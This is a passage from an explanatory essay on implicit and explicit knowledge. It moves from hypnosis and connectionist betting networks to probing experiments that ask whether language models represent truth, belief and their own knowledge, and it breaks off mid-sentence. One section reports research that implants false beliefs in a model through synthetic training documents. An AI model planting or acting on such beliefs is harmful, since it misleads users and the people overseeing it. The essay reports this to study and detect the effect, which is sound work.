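| | Normal task | Hypnotic suggestion | Voluntary request |
|---|---|---|---|
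| Extra time for conflicting words | 100 ms | 72 ms | 68 ms |
| Sense of control (0 to 3) | 2.44 | 1.48 | 2.06 |

The suggestion and the request worked about equally well, although people felt less in control with the suggestion. The results were about 3.7 times as likely if the two were equally effective as they were under the researchers' model, in which hypnosis worked better.

That is moderate evidence, and their pilot study with 30 people had supported the opposite conclusion. In the pilot, the suggestion reduced the delay by 34 ms while the request reduced it by only 9 ms, and the results favoured an advantage for hypnosis by a factor of 4. Before the main study, Palfi and colleagues reworded the request to make clear that people could deliberately use the same strategy. This may explain the different result, but a replication with the new wording would make the case stronger.

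People also reported feeling slightly hypnotised during the voluntary request. Some may have responded to it as they did to the suggestion, which would make the two conditions similar even if hypnosis has a special effect. The study also tested whether a lack of awareness changes what people can do, not whether a higher-order thought makes an intention conscious.

In their chapter, Dienes and Perner also predicted that disrupting the front of the brain would make people less responsive to hypnosis, especially when a suggestion requires a lot of control. A rival theory, on which hypnosis weakens this control, predicted the opposite. Palfi and colleagues cite later experiments in which magnetic stimulation of a frontal area, or alcohol, made people more responsive. They still count this in favour of cold control, because the area also seems to help people monitor their own mental states. But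 they acknowledge that it may affect other abilities too, so the rival theory can also explain the results.

### Could there be experience without a higher-order thought?

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes experience from access. A person has access to information if they can use it to reason, speak and act. Suppose someone deep in conversation suddenly notices that a fridge has been humming for some time. Under Block's distinction, they may have experienced the hum all along, even though it played no part in their thinking. If people can have experiences like this without even being able to think about them, both versions of the higher-order theory are false.

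Perner and Dienes answer that people have different intuitions about Block's examples, so a theory of consciousness should be judged by its predictions in areas such as implicit learning. But experiments on implicit learning measure access, meaning what people report, choose and control. Even if every prediction came true, Block could accept the theory as an account of access and deny that it explains experience.

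Children and animals also pose a problem for the theory. If conscious seeing requires the thought "I see that", a creature with no concept of seeing never sees anything consciously. Dienes and Perner reply that a primitive concept is enough, and that a child doesn't need to understand how objects cause visual experiences. This makes the theory less demanding, but it still implies that an animal without even a primitive concept of seeing has no conscious vision. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the theory.

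Other theories don't require a higher-order state. The commentators O'Brien and Opie hold that a stable pattern of activity in a network can be enough for consciousness. Dienes and Perner reject this because they think the system must also be able to represent its own states. This requirement is part of their own theory, so it isn't an independent argument against O'Brien and Opie.

They have a better answer to psychologists who hold that *all* mental representations are conscious. They think flashed words that affect people's behaviour without their knowledge refute this view. Its defenders could reply that these representations aren't mental, just as cells that detect glucose in the liver aren't. But if the defenders say this about every unconscious representation, no experiment could count against their view.

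### If the theory of consciousness is false

O'Brien and Opie claimed that Dienes and Perner's account rests mostly on the higher-order theory. Perner and Dienes deny this, and they are largely right. The definition of explicit representation doesn't depend on the theory, and neither does the order in which the parts of a fact can become explicit. Someone whose "guesses" are reliably correct does not represent that they know, whether or not we call their knowledge unconscious.

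Without the theory, though, Dienes and Perner can't infer that a person isn't conscious of what they know just because the person doesn't represent that they know it. The hierarchy alone doesn't rule out that someone who represents only the property "butter" has a conscious experience of the word. Dienes and Perner would also lose their explanation of why people are usually conscious of the facts they can report. They could still explain why answering a direct question requires predication and why planning requires a marker for what is real.

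## Can a network come to represent what its connections have learned?

People who sort letter strings well without knowing the rules may store what they have learned in the strengths of the connections between their neurons. Connectionists study this idea with artificial networks, whose units pass activity to each other along connections. They call the strength of a connection its weight.

In 1989 Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland trained a network to predict the next item in sequences generated by an artificial grammar. The activity of its inner units came to reflect the structure of the grammar, but the network could use what it had learned only for these predictions. Psychologists sometimes say such knowledge is "in" the system without being available "for" it.

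### Why no unit stands for a weight

Suppose unit A has an activity of 0.8, and its connection to unit B has a weight of 0.5. B receives the product, 0.4. It would also receive 0.4 if A's activity were 0.4 and the weight were 1, so neither B nor any unit further along can respond to the weight separately. They also can't respond to how well founded the weight is, because B receives 0.4 whether the weight was learned from five examples or five thousand.

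This makes weights a clear case of attitude-implicit knowledge. They guide what the network does, but the network has no state that would differ if a weight were inaccurate.

Perner and Dienes still count a weight as a representation. Their example is a Hebbian network, which strengthens the connection between two units when both are active. If one unit stands for clouds and the other for rain, the weight between them has the function of indicating how closely clouds and rain are related. The weight can also misrepresent this, because the network will learn a false value if smoke often activates the "clouds" unit. By Dienes and Perner's definition, the weight explicitly represents how closely the two are related, but leaves implicit that this is a fact and that the network knows it.

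A system could also do well at the grammar task by storing whole strings and comparing new ones with them. The commentators Vokey and Higham called the grammatical knowledge in such a store "latent" and questioned whether it was implicit. Perner and Dienes agree that latent knowledge need not be implicit, because a person might remember the stored strings and could explain how a new one resembled them. The knowledge would be implicit if the strings came to mind but the person did not link them to the study phase, or if the person believed the resulting judgement was a guess.

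### Is there knowledge that nothing represents?

Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999), in *Fishing with the wrong nets*, argued that Dienes and Perner had left no useful role for implicit knowledge. Whenever something affects behaviour, Dienes and Perner look for a representation that is just explicit enough to explain the effect. When the word "butter" is flashed, for example, they say that the person explicitly represents "butter". Jiménez and Cleeremans concluded that, on this account, only explicit knowledge can have effects.

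Their alternative is knowledge that affects behaviour without being a separate representation. For example, reading a word makes it easier to read again, perhaps because the first reading tuned the pathway that processes the word without creating a record that the rest of the brain could use.

Perner and Dienes's general reply is that implicit knowledge always includes something explicit that has effects. This accepts part of the objection but weakens the theory only slightly, because a state can be explicit about one content and implicit about another. The weight between "clouds" and "rain" has effects and is still implicit as knowledge.

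Dienes and Perner also reply that a tuned pathway is a representation if it has the function of indicating something. Jiménez and Cleeremans could deny that it has this function. A muscle's strength also varies with the loads it has lifted, and the body adapts this way because it helps with later loads, but we wouldn't say that the muscle represents those loads. Dienes and Perner could exclude the muscle, because they say that a state indicates something partly because the rest of the system uses it as information. But it isn't obvious that a network uses its weights as information, since other units receive only the activity that has passed through the weights.

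It is also harder to say what a weight represents in a larger network, because such networks usually spread each regularity over many weights, and each weight contributes to many regularities. Perner and Dienes can reply that the weights represent the regularities together, since they don't require a representation's content to divide into reusable parts. This reply shows that their framework has a place for weights, but it doesn't show that every change to a pathway creates a representation, so Jiménez and Cleeremans may be right about some cases. On either view, the network still lacks a state that represents its own accuracy.

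### Adding a network that bets

Cleeremans later worked on how a network might acquire such a state. In *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (2007), Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali started from higher-order thought theory and asked what computational mechanisms could make someone conscious of being conscious. In *Know thyself* (2010), Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans simulated three experiments that Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had published in 2007, in which people bet high or low on each of their answers.

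In each simulation, a first network does the task and a second network bets on its answers. The version for the grammar task works like this:

1. The first network learns to copy its input. For each position in a string, it outputs the letter whose unit is most active. It copies strings that fit the grammar better than strings that break it, which gives it a way to classify them.
2. The second network has a layer of units that compare the first network's input with its output. Suppose the input at one position is M, with an activity of 1 for M and 0 for T. If the output activities are 0.9 and 0.1, the differences are small. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the first network still outputs M, but the differences are large. The comparison therefore contains information that is missing from the answer.
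3. These differences feed into two units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. Before the grammar task, the researchers gave both networks random patterns and let the first network learn from only half of them. They trained the second network to bet high when the first network's input and output matched, and low when they didn't.
4. They then reset the first network's connections and froze the second network's.
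5. The first network learned strings from the grammar, either briefly or for longer. It then classified test strings while the second network bet on its answers.

Without the preliminary training, the second network could learn that certain strings usually lead to correct answers, and bet well while representing nothing about the first network. Because it learned to bet on random patterns instead, it has to rely on how well the input and output match, which is a more general cue.

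The simulation of blindsight is less demanding. The networks learned to locate stimuli and to bet at the same time. The researchers then tested them on the same stimuli, with and without added noise. The noisy versions stood for lights too faint for the blindsight patient G.Y. to see consciously.

### Comparing the networks with people

A bet is advantageous if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. The table gives the results for people and for sets of 15 networks. The last two columns follow from the percentages that Pasquali and colleagues report.

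| | Right answers | Advantageous bets | High bets when right | High bets when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.Y., faint stimuli | 74% | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, noisy stimuli | 79% | 49% | 37% | 9% |
| G.Y., clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, clear stimuli | 80% | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| People not told the grammar | 81% | 49% | 45% | 33% |
| Networks, short training | 72% | 56% | 51% | 30% |
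| People told the grammar | 73% | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Networks, long training | 98% | 65% | 65% | 25% |

Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the simulations fit the human data well. In both tasks, the networks, like people, bet advantageously more often in the condition that stood for awareness. With noisy stimuli, about half of the networks' bets were advantageous, which Pasquali and colleagues treat as chance.

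But the last two columns show that the networks' bets gave some indication of which answers were right, while G.Y.'s bets on faint stimuli gave no useful indication. He was right on 67% of his high bets and 76% of his low ones, whereas the networks were right on 94% of their high bets and 72% of their low ones. The networks made few advantageous bets mainly because they bet low so often, including on most of their right answers. The percentages combine 15 networks, so differences between networks could explain some of this pattern. Still, these figures look more like caution combined with some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than like confidence unrelated to accuracy.

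The grammar simulation has a different problem. When Persaud and colleagues told people the rules, they also showed the test strings for less time to stop accuracy from rising. People's bets improved, but their answers didn't. Pasquali and colleagues couldn't tell a network the rules, so they trained the first network for longer, and its accuracy rose from 72% to 98%. The simulation therefore doesn't show how someone could get better at judging their answers without getting more of them right.

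The networks with long training also bet low on more than a third of strings, although almost all their answers were right. The preliminary training may be partly responsible. To reject an ungrammatical string correctly, the first network has to copy it badly, and the second network has learned to bet low on bad copies.

### What the second network represents

In the grammar simulation, the researchers trained the high-bet unit to indicate that the first network is right about something, so that is the unit's function. The unit therefore represents, at least roughly, that the first network's representation is accurate, which is metarepresentation (1) in Dienes and Perner's list.

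The second network doesn't represent that the first network treats its answer as accurate, or that the answer has a proper cause. Nothing feeds back from the second network to the first, so the first outputs an answer on every trial, whatever the bet. A lucky answer and a well-founded one would lead to the same bet if their inputs and outputs matched equally well. The second network also has no state that represents whose answer it is. It is therefore similar to the monitor that flags the animal detector's records as reliable, except that it learns to do this.

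By Dienes and Perner's standard, knowledge is attitude-explicit only if the system represents the attitude of knowing. Pasquali and colleagues think that representing accuracy is enough, which is too generous by that standard. The betting units also produce the same bet for every string with the same degree of match, so they don't represent *what* the first network has got right.

The second network also doesn't represent what the first network's connections have learned, because it receives only the first network's activity. It can indicate that an answer about MVXVV is probably right, but it has no state for "an M can start a string". In Dienes and Scott's terms for people, it represents something about judgment knowledge but leaves structural knowledge as implicit as before, so a person in this position would call the answer an intuition.

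A system can bet well without a second network. Suppose it gives each string a familiarity score from 0 to 100 and accepts any string above 50. It could bet high on scores below 30 or above 70, and low on those in between. Psychologists often model confidence this way, using signal detection theory. Pasquali and colleagues point out that their second network uses the pattern of errors in the copy instead of the strength of one signal, and can transfer its skill to new material. These are real differences in design, but the simpler system's bets could also vary with its accuracy, so we can't tell from people's betting alone which design the brain uses.

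### Betting on cards

The third simulation models the Iowa gambling task. People choose cards from four decks, some of which pay large rewards but lose money in the long run because their penalties are also large. In Persaud and colleagues' version, people bet on each card before turning it over. They usually learned to choose good decks long before they learned to bet well. But when the experimenters regularly asked them detailed questions about the decks, such as how much they expected to win from ten cards, their betting improved along with their choices.

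Here the first network learned which deck to choose, and its inner units fed into the second network. The second network learned from each card to bet high on rewards and low on penalties. In one set of networks, the researchers made the second network learn slowly, and its betting lagged behind the first network's choices. The lag nearly disappeared in another set, where the second network learned quickly. This reproduces the human pattern, but the researchers set the learning rates themselves. The simulation shows, unsurprisingly, that slow learning in the second network is enough to produce a lag, but it doesn't explain why questions about the decks would speed up learning.

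Pasquali and colleagues say that this second network doesn't make knowledge attitude-explicit, because it depends on the first network's processing and doesn't represent the first network's accuracy. The second reason is more convincing. In this simulation, the function of a high bet is to indicate that the card will win, which is a fact about the card. A network could learn to make such bets without representing anything about another network's knowledge. Pasquali and colleagues accept that people could do the same, so good betting in this task is weak evidence of awareness.

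They also suggest that the two kinds of learning are stages of development. A child might first learn from feedback how to bet on particular tasks, then gradually acquire a general ability to judge whether their answers are accurate. None of the simulations includes this transition, and the preliminary training on random patterns takes its place.

In *Principles for Implicit Learning*, Cleeremans (1997) argued that implicit and explicit knowledge need not belong to separate parts of the mind. This fits the simulations, in which the first network's knowledge stays where it is and a second network learns to evaluate it. In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues propose that the brain continuously and unconsciously learns to describe its own activity to itself. They add that a creature has experiences only if it has learned to care about some of its states more than others.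 The betting networks have nothing that corresponds to caring, and Pasquali and colleagues state that none of them is conscious.

### Records with numbers attached

ACT-R avoids the difficulty of extracting knowledge from weights because its chunks are symbolic records, such as the one that connects "hare" with a list. Each chunk also has a numerical activation, which affects how quickly and reliably the program can retrieve it. Without the influence of the current context, the activation is:

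B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

Each t is the time in seconds since one use of the chunk. If the program used a chunk 4 seconds ago and 25 seconds ago, B is ln(0.5 + 0.2), or about −0.36. If it used another chunk only once, 100 seconds ago, B is ln(0.1), or about −2.30, so that chunk is harder to retrieve.

The program's rules can read a chunk's contents but not its activation. Like a weight, activation therefore affects what the program does without being available to it. At most, the program could infer that a chunk was highly active from how quickly it was retrieved, much as a person might conclude from answering quickly that they must have known the answer.

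Activation also estimates how likely the program is to need a chunk, which is different from how likely the chunk is to be true. Someone who has often heard that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and only once that it is Canberra, will have a more active chunk for the false claim. This is another reason to doubt that activation could mark something as a fact, which Alibali and Koedinger's account of children's gestures seemed to require.

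In *Implicit versus explicit*, Taatgen (1999) uses ACT-R to explain the difference between implicit and explicit *learning*, which he thinks Dienes and Perner leave out. In his view, implicit learning comes from the mind's basic mechanisms, and explicit learning comes from strategies that exploit them. For example, the activation of a phone number rises automatically each time a person uses the number. A person who repeats it on purpose is using a strategy that exploits this. Taatgen considers his view consistent with Dienes and Perner's theory, and the two answer different questions. Someone could learn a rule by a deliberate strategy and later apply it without representing it as knowledge, or learn it without trying and later realise that they know it.

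Alibali and Koedinger thought ACT-R could explain how a student can state a theorem but fail to use it, and that Dienes and Perner's account could not. Perner and Dienes reply that the student may not realise that the theorem is relevant, or may lack other knowledge that the problem requires. They also warn against confusing how explicit a rule is with how general it is. Suppose two students see the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7. One might notice that the amount added to the first number grows by one each time, from 2 to 3 to 4. The other might find the rule y = 2x + 1. The second rule is much easier to apply to a number like 500, but both students may know their rules equally explicitly.

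A programmer can give ACT-R a chunk for almost any part of Dienes and Perner's hierarchy, including "I know that 'hare' was on the list". The betting networks can't represent anything so detailed, but they learn from feedback which answers are likely to be right. ACT-R's activation equation doesn't train it to do this. The equation would make the "I know" chunk easier to retrieve every time the program used it, even if "hare" had never been on the list.

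## Do language models represent what is true and who believes it?

ACT-R can store "'hare' was on the list" because a programmer gave it a format for such records. A large language model has no ready-made format for them. It is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. It stores what it learns in its weights. When it reads a text, every layer also produces a list of numbers for each token, and this activity differs from one text to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token.

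Researchers have looked in these numbers for "binding", which corresponds closely to Dienes and Perner's predication, and for "truth directions", which correspond more loosely to factuality. The researchers weren't testing the hierarchy, so matching their results to its levels is an interpretation. The match is uncertain partly because a pattern that separates true sentences from false ones might mark something as a fact or mark a sentence as accurate, which Dienes and Perner treat as different things to represent.

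### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activity. They might record the activity h at one layer for a thousand statements that they have labelled true or false. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h)

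The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If h contained only the numbers 3 and −1, and the probe's weights were 0.5 and 1, the weighted sum would be 0.5 and the probability about 0.62. The list of weights, w, defines a direction in the space of possible activity. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, researchers call this direction a truth direction.

A successful probe shows that an observer can find the information in the network, but the network may not use it. Suppose a wire in the animal detector warms up whenever the "cat" state is on. An engineer could detect cats with a thermometer, but nothing in the detector responds to the warmth, so the warmth doesn't have the function of indicating cats. Dienes and Perner's definition of explicit representation requires such a function.

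Researchers can go further by changing the activity and seeing whether the output changes. In steering, they add a direction to the activity, for example to push it towards "true". In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two texts and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a representation that predicts truth as only a candidate place to intervene, because an intervention involves a stronger claim than prediction does. A changed answer could still just mean that the intervention disrupted the network. The most convincing interventions produce a specific new answer that the researchers predicted.

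### Who loves what

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this method to study how language models keep track of which property belongs to which individual. They gave the models pairs of texts like these:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea |
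| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They then copied the activity at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the first. The new answer depends on what that activity contains:

- If it contains a position, "the second pair", the model will answer "jam".
- If it contains the name "Ann", the model will look up Ann in the first text and answer "ale".
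- If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the model will answer "pie".

The researchers found all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). In the smallest model, with lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. A simulation that combined all three agreed 95% with the models' next-word predictions.

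"Jam" and "ale" are the most informative results, because neither is the correct answer to either question. To answer "ale", the model has to combine "Ann" from one text with a link between Ann and ale from the other. A model that stored only compound states such as "Ann loves pie" couldn't do this. The models therefore have something like the detector's separate "left" and "cat" states, with a link they can use to answer questions. This is good evidence for explicit predication, at least in short, formulaic texts. It doesn't show that the model takes Ann's love of ale to be a fact, since the model only has to keep track of what the text states.

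### The search for a truth direction

In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels for which statements were true. Because a statement and its negation can't both be true, they searched for a direction that gave the two opposite values. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and found that the probes also worked on other topics. They also shifted the activity from true to false and from false to true, and measured the effect on whether the model labelled a statement as true.

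*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether the wording of the statements could explain Marks and Tegmark's results. Their probes, trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.49. But a probe trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.07 in a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 in one with 70 billion. The smaller model's probe was wrong almost every time, which suggests that it had learned something related to the order of the numbers instead of truth.

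Negation can cause the same kind of reversal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones, as we would expect if they detected whether the city and country belonged together. In the middle layers, the probes classified negated statements correctly.

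The probes did much worse when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same task with five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was there but in a different direction. Asking the model beforehand whether a statement was correct also changed the direction considerably. These probes didn't find a general marker for facts, which should work the same way whatever the fact is about.

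Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general direction may exist despite such failures, and that the training may have missed it. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on statements that were true by definition, by experience, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. Probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. These probes were close to chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, but a probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on everything.

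The experiment counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. A probe that accepts this sentence along with real facts isn't detecting what Dienes and Perner call factuality, because a marker of factuality has to separate what is real from what is pretended. The model may also represent that Frodo is fictional, but not in the truth direction.

### Truth, familiarity and missing information

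A probe might also detect how likely or familiar a statement is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on four model families, using statements increasingly unlike the models' training text, and concluded that the signal relies on superficial resemblance. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for false claims that people in some past era believed has a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. This suggests that the truth probe detects more than whether a claim sounds believable, although the paper acknowledges that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

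A model may also have no information about a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, invented places, medicines and words to make statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models, common probes often classified these statements confidently as true or false. A probe with a third category, "neither", did better, and its directions for true and false weren't opposites. The models therefore seem to have one signal for statements that contradict what they have learned and another for statements they have no information about. The second signal could simply be a response to unfamiliar names, since all the "neither" statements contained them.

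### Do truth directions affect answers?

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along truth directions switched the models' "true" and "false" labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen. But anything that made a model more likely to output the word "true" could have a similar effect.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a test that avoids this problem. They changed a model's activity after a fragment such as "The city of Riga is in", then compared the effect on the correct ending, "Latvia", with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The effect of their best truth direction was 0.44 standard deviations larger on the correct ending than on the random one, compared with 0.16 for a direction found by Marks and Tegmark's method.

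Ying and colleagues also tried steering Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. On average, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model does. If so, a researcher can use the general direction to monitor the model even though the model doesn't use it as a marker for facts.

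### True in this conversation

A truth direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of the real answer. The probe's readings reversed along with the model's answers. They then trained a new probe that gave the right readings with or without this instruction.

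The new probe's readings still reversed on some topics. The researchers replayed one conversation as though Gemma had produced it. In it, a model talked about the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Gemma answered 78% of questions about chakras correctly before the conversation and none afterwards, and the probe now classified the false answers as factual. Gemma still answered 95% of general factual questions correctly, and the probe's readings for those questions were mostly stable. After the model told a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for questions about the story hardly changed.

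Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge hadn't changed. Like the child with the banana telephone, the model may have a marker for pretence, but this direction isn't that marker, because the probe classifies claims that are true only within the role as factual.

The researchers took these readings after the answer was in the text, so the readings can't show what caused the answer. In separate tests, they steered the model before it answered, and the same steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

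### Facts implanted by training

Training can also give a model a false belief, or at least something that works like one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents about a world where, for example, people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven. For most false claims taught this way, the model also stuck to the claim when another model argued against it.

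Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity. The researchers then tried a stricter test in a smaller model, implanting 20 true and 20 false claims and training probes specifically to tell truths from falsehoods. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, including all the false claims about events after the model's original training.

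Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't mean the model disbelieves a claim. The artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have picked up on this. The probe also relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which hints that the model separates supposition from fact somewhere in its activity.

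Standard probes also classified false claims as true when models received them in their instructions instead of learning them through training, but these models often abandoned the claims when challenged. A probe can therefore classify two claims the same way even though the model uses them differently. Dienes and Perner hold that knowledge depends on how a claim is used, so researchers have to check what a model does with a claim as well as how a probe classifies it.

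Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, directly studied how models use beliefs. They asked models for 16 judgements or decisions on each of 500 cases in three areas, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For each case, they inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, these predictions usually put the cases in the right order, with scores of 0.8 to 0.95 where 0.5 is chance. The models therefore behave as if they use a fairly stable record of how likely something is. But the degree of belief is part of the researchers' statistical model and needn't correspond to any single state in the network.

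### "I believe that"

To represent other people's attitudes, a model must separate what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify…*, they put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The newest models were more than 90% reliable at judging whether statements were true, but they had trouble with false statements that began "I believe that".

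One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open models on this task, including some from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. On average, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false. With "I vaguely remember" in place of "I believe", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher when X was false.

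The models often seem to answer whether X is true instead of whether someone believes it. When X was false, they were right only 25% of the time if they checked the facts in their written reasoning, compared with 76% otherwise. Telling them not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar verbs. Most of the errors therefore show that the truth of a claim easily interferes with judging whether someone believes it, not that the models are unable to represent a user's belief.

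Nguyen and Salim also weakened the models' attention to the claim X. Attention is the mechanism that lets one token draw on information from earlier ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. Attention to the claim therefore caused some of this model's errors, but the other nine models showed little or no consistent improvement.

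Closed models have done well on other tests. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above human participants on false-belief tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same as them. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. But a model can answer correctly and still make mistakes about who knows what. *OmniToM* (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5, to list and label the beliefs of characters in stories. Some models answered every final question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was away.

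### How a model finds a character's belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for the mechanism that models use to answer questions about characters' beliefs, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. In a second version, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea".

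The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second story into the model's run on the first. When they did this in layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activity evidently meant "the first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the first story. When they copied activity from after layer 56, the answer became "tea", because by then the model had already retrieved the word. The effects were consistent across 80 cases that the model had answered correctly.

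This is strong evidence that the model links a character, an object and its contents, but weaker evidence that it represents belief. Carla filled the cup herself, so the model could answer by looking up what she put in it. Questions about the other character's container test ignorance rather than false belief, because the correct answer is "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues also studied stories that state whether one character can see what the other does. They report that the model forms a separate marker for who can see whom and uses it to add to the beliefs it attributes to the observing character. This is closer to representing an attitude, because the marker concerns a character's access to a fact, not just the fact.

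### Which levels have causal evidence?

The best causal evidence is for predication, the linking of properties to individuals. Researchers changed these links in the model and correctly predicted which wrong answer it would give. These experiments also show that the model has reusable states for the individuals and properties themselves.

The causal evidence about truth is weaker. Some directions affect which answers a model gives, but the effects on factual answers are small, and the direction that detects truth most generally didn't improve them. The evidence that models distinguish what is real from what is pretended or supposed comes only from readouts, such as the features for hypothetical scenarios. None of these interventions tested whether a model marks a fact as past or present.

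There is causal evidence that language models track which character has access to which fact. The evidence that they distinguish a character's false belief from reality comes mostly from their answers, which still change with the wording of the question.

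## Do language models represent that they know something?

Chatbots often write "I know" or "I'm not sure", but they learned to write from text in which people say such things, so these phrases alone don't show that chatbots internally represent what they know.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked language models which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, so "BMW" is an easy mistake. The table shows what a model that answers correctly would still need before we could say that it represents each further part of "I know that Volvo Buses makes it".

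| What the model represents | What it would need |
|---|---|
| only the answer | probabilities that match how often it is right |
| that it has the right answer | an internal state that indicates "known" or "unknown" and controls whether it answers |
| why the answer is reliable | a state that differs between remembering the answer, reading it in the conversation and guessing it |
| that the knowledge is its own | a state that would differ if the knowledge belonged to someone else |

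### Probabilities that match accuracy

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice questions, as long as the options were labeled with letters and the model could see them all before choosing.

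The knowledge could still be entirely implicit. Training gives the probability of "(B)" the function of indicating how likely "(B)" is to come next in the text. That likelihood is a fact about the text, and the model can represent it without representing anything about itself.

The researchers also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. With a few examples in the prompt, the models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well. But this is still a judgement about the world, since whether James Monroe was the third US president doesn't depend on the model. The models also had no explicit way to tell whether they or someone else had written the proposed answer.

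Kadavath and colleagues gave language models an extra output and trained them to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. For each training question, a model produced 30 answers. If 20 were right, the researchers labelled the question "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" 10 times. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions scored 0.86 on new trivia questions, where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing code and 0.61 on completing stories. Training on all four kinds of task raised the score for code to 0.88 and the score for stories to 0.85.

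The extra output resembles the second network that bets on a first network's answers. Training gives the output the function of indicating accuracy, but the model may have had no state with that function before this training. The output also doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking at random. Its "I know" score would then be high, even though it wouldn't meet Dienes and Perner's condition that knowledge has a proper cause.

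### Correct answers that a model never gives

A model's activity can also contain information about the right answer that its output doesn't reflect. Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured knowledge of a fact, K, by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers:

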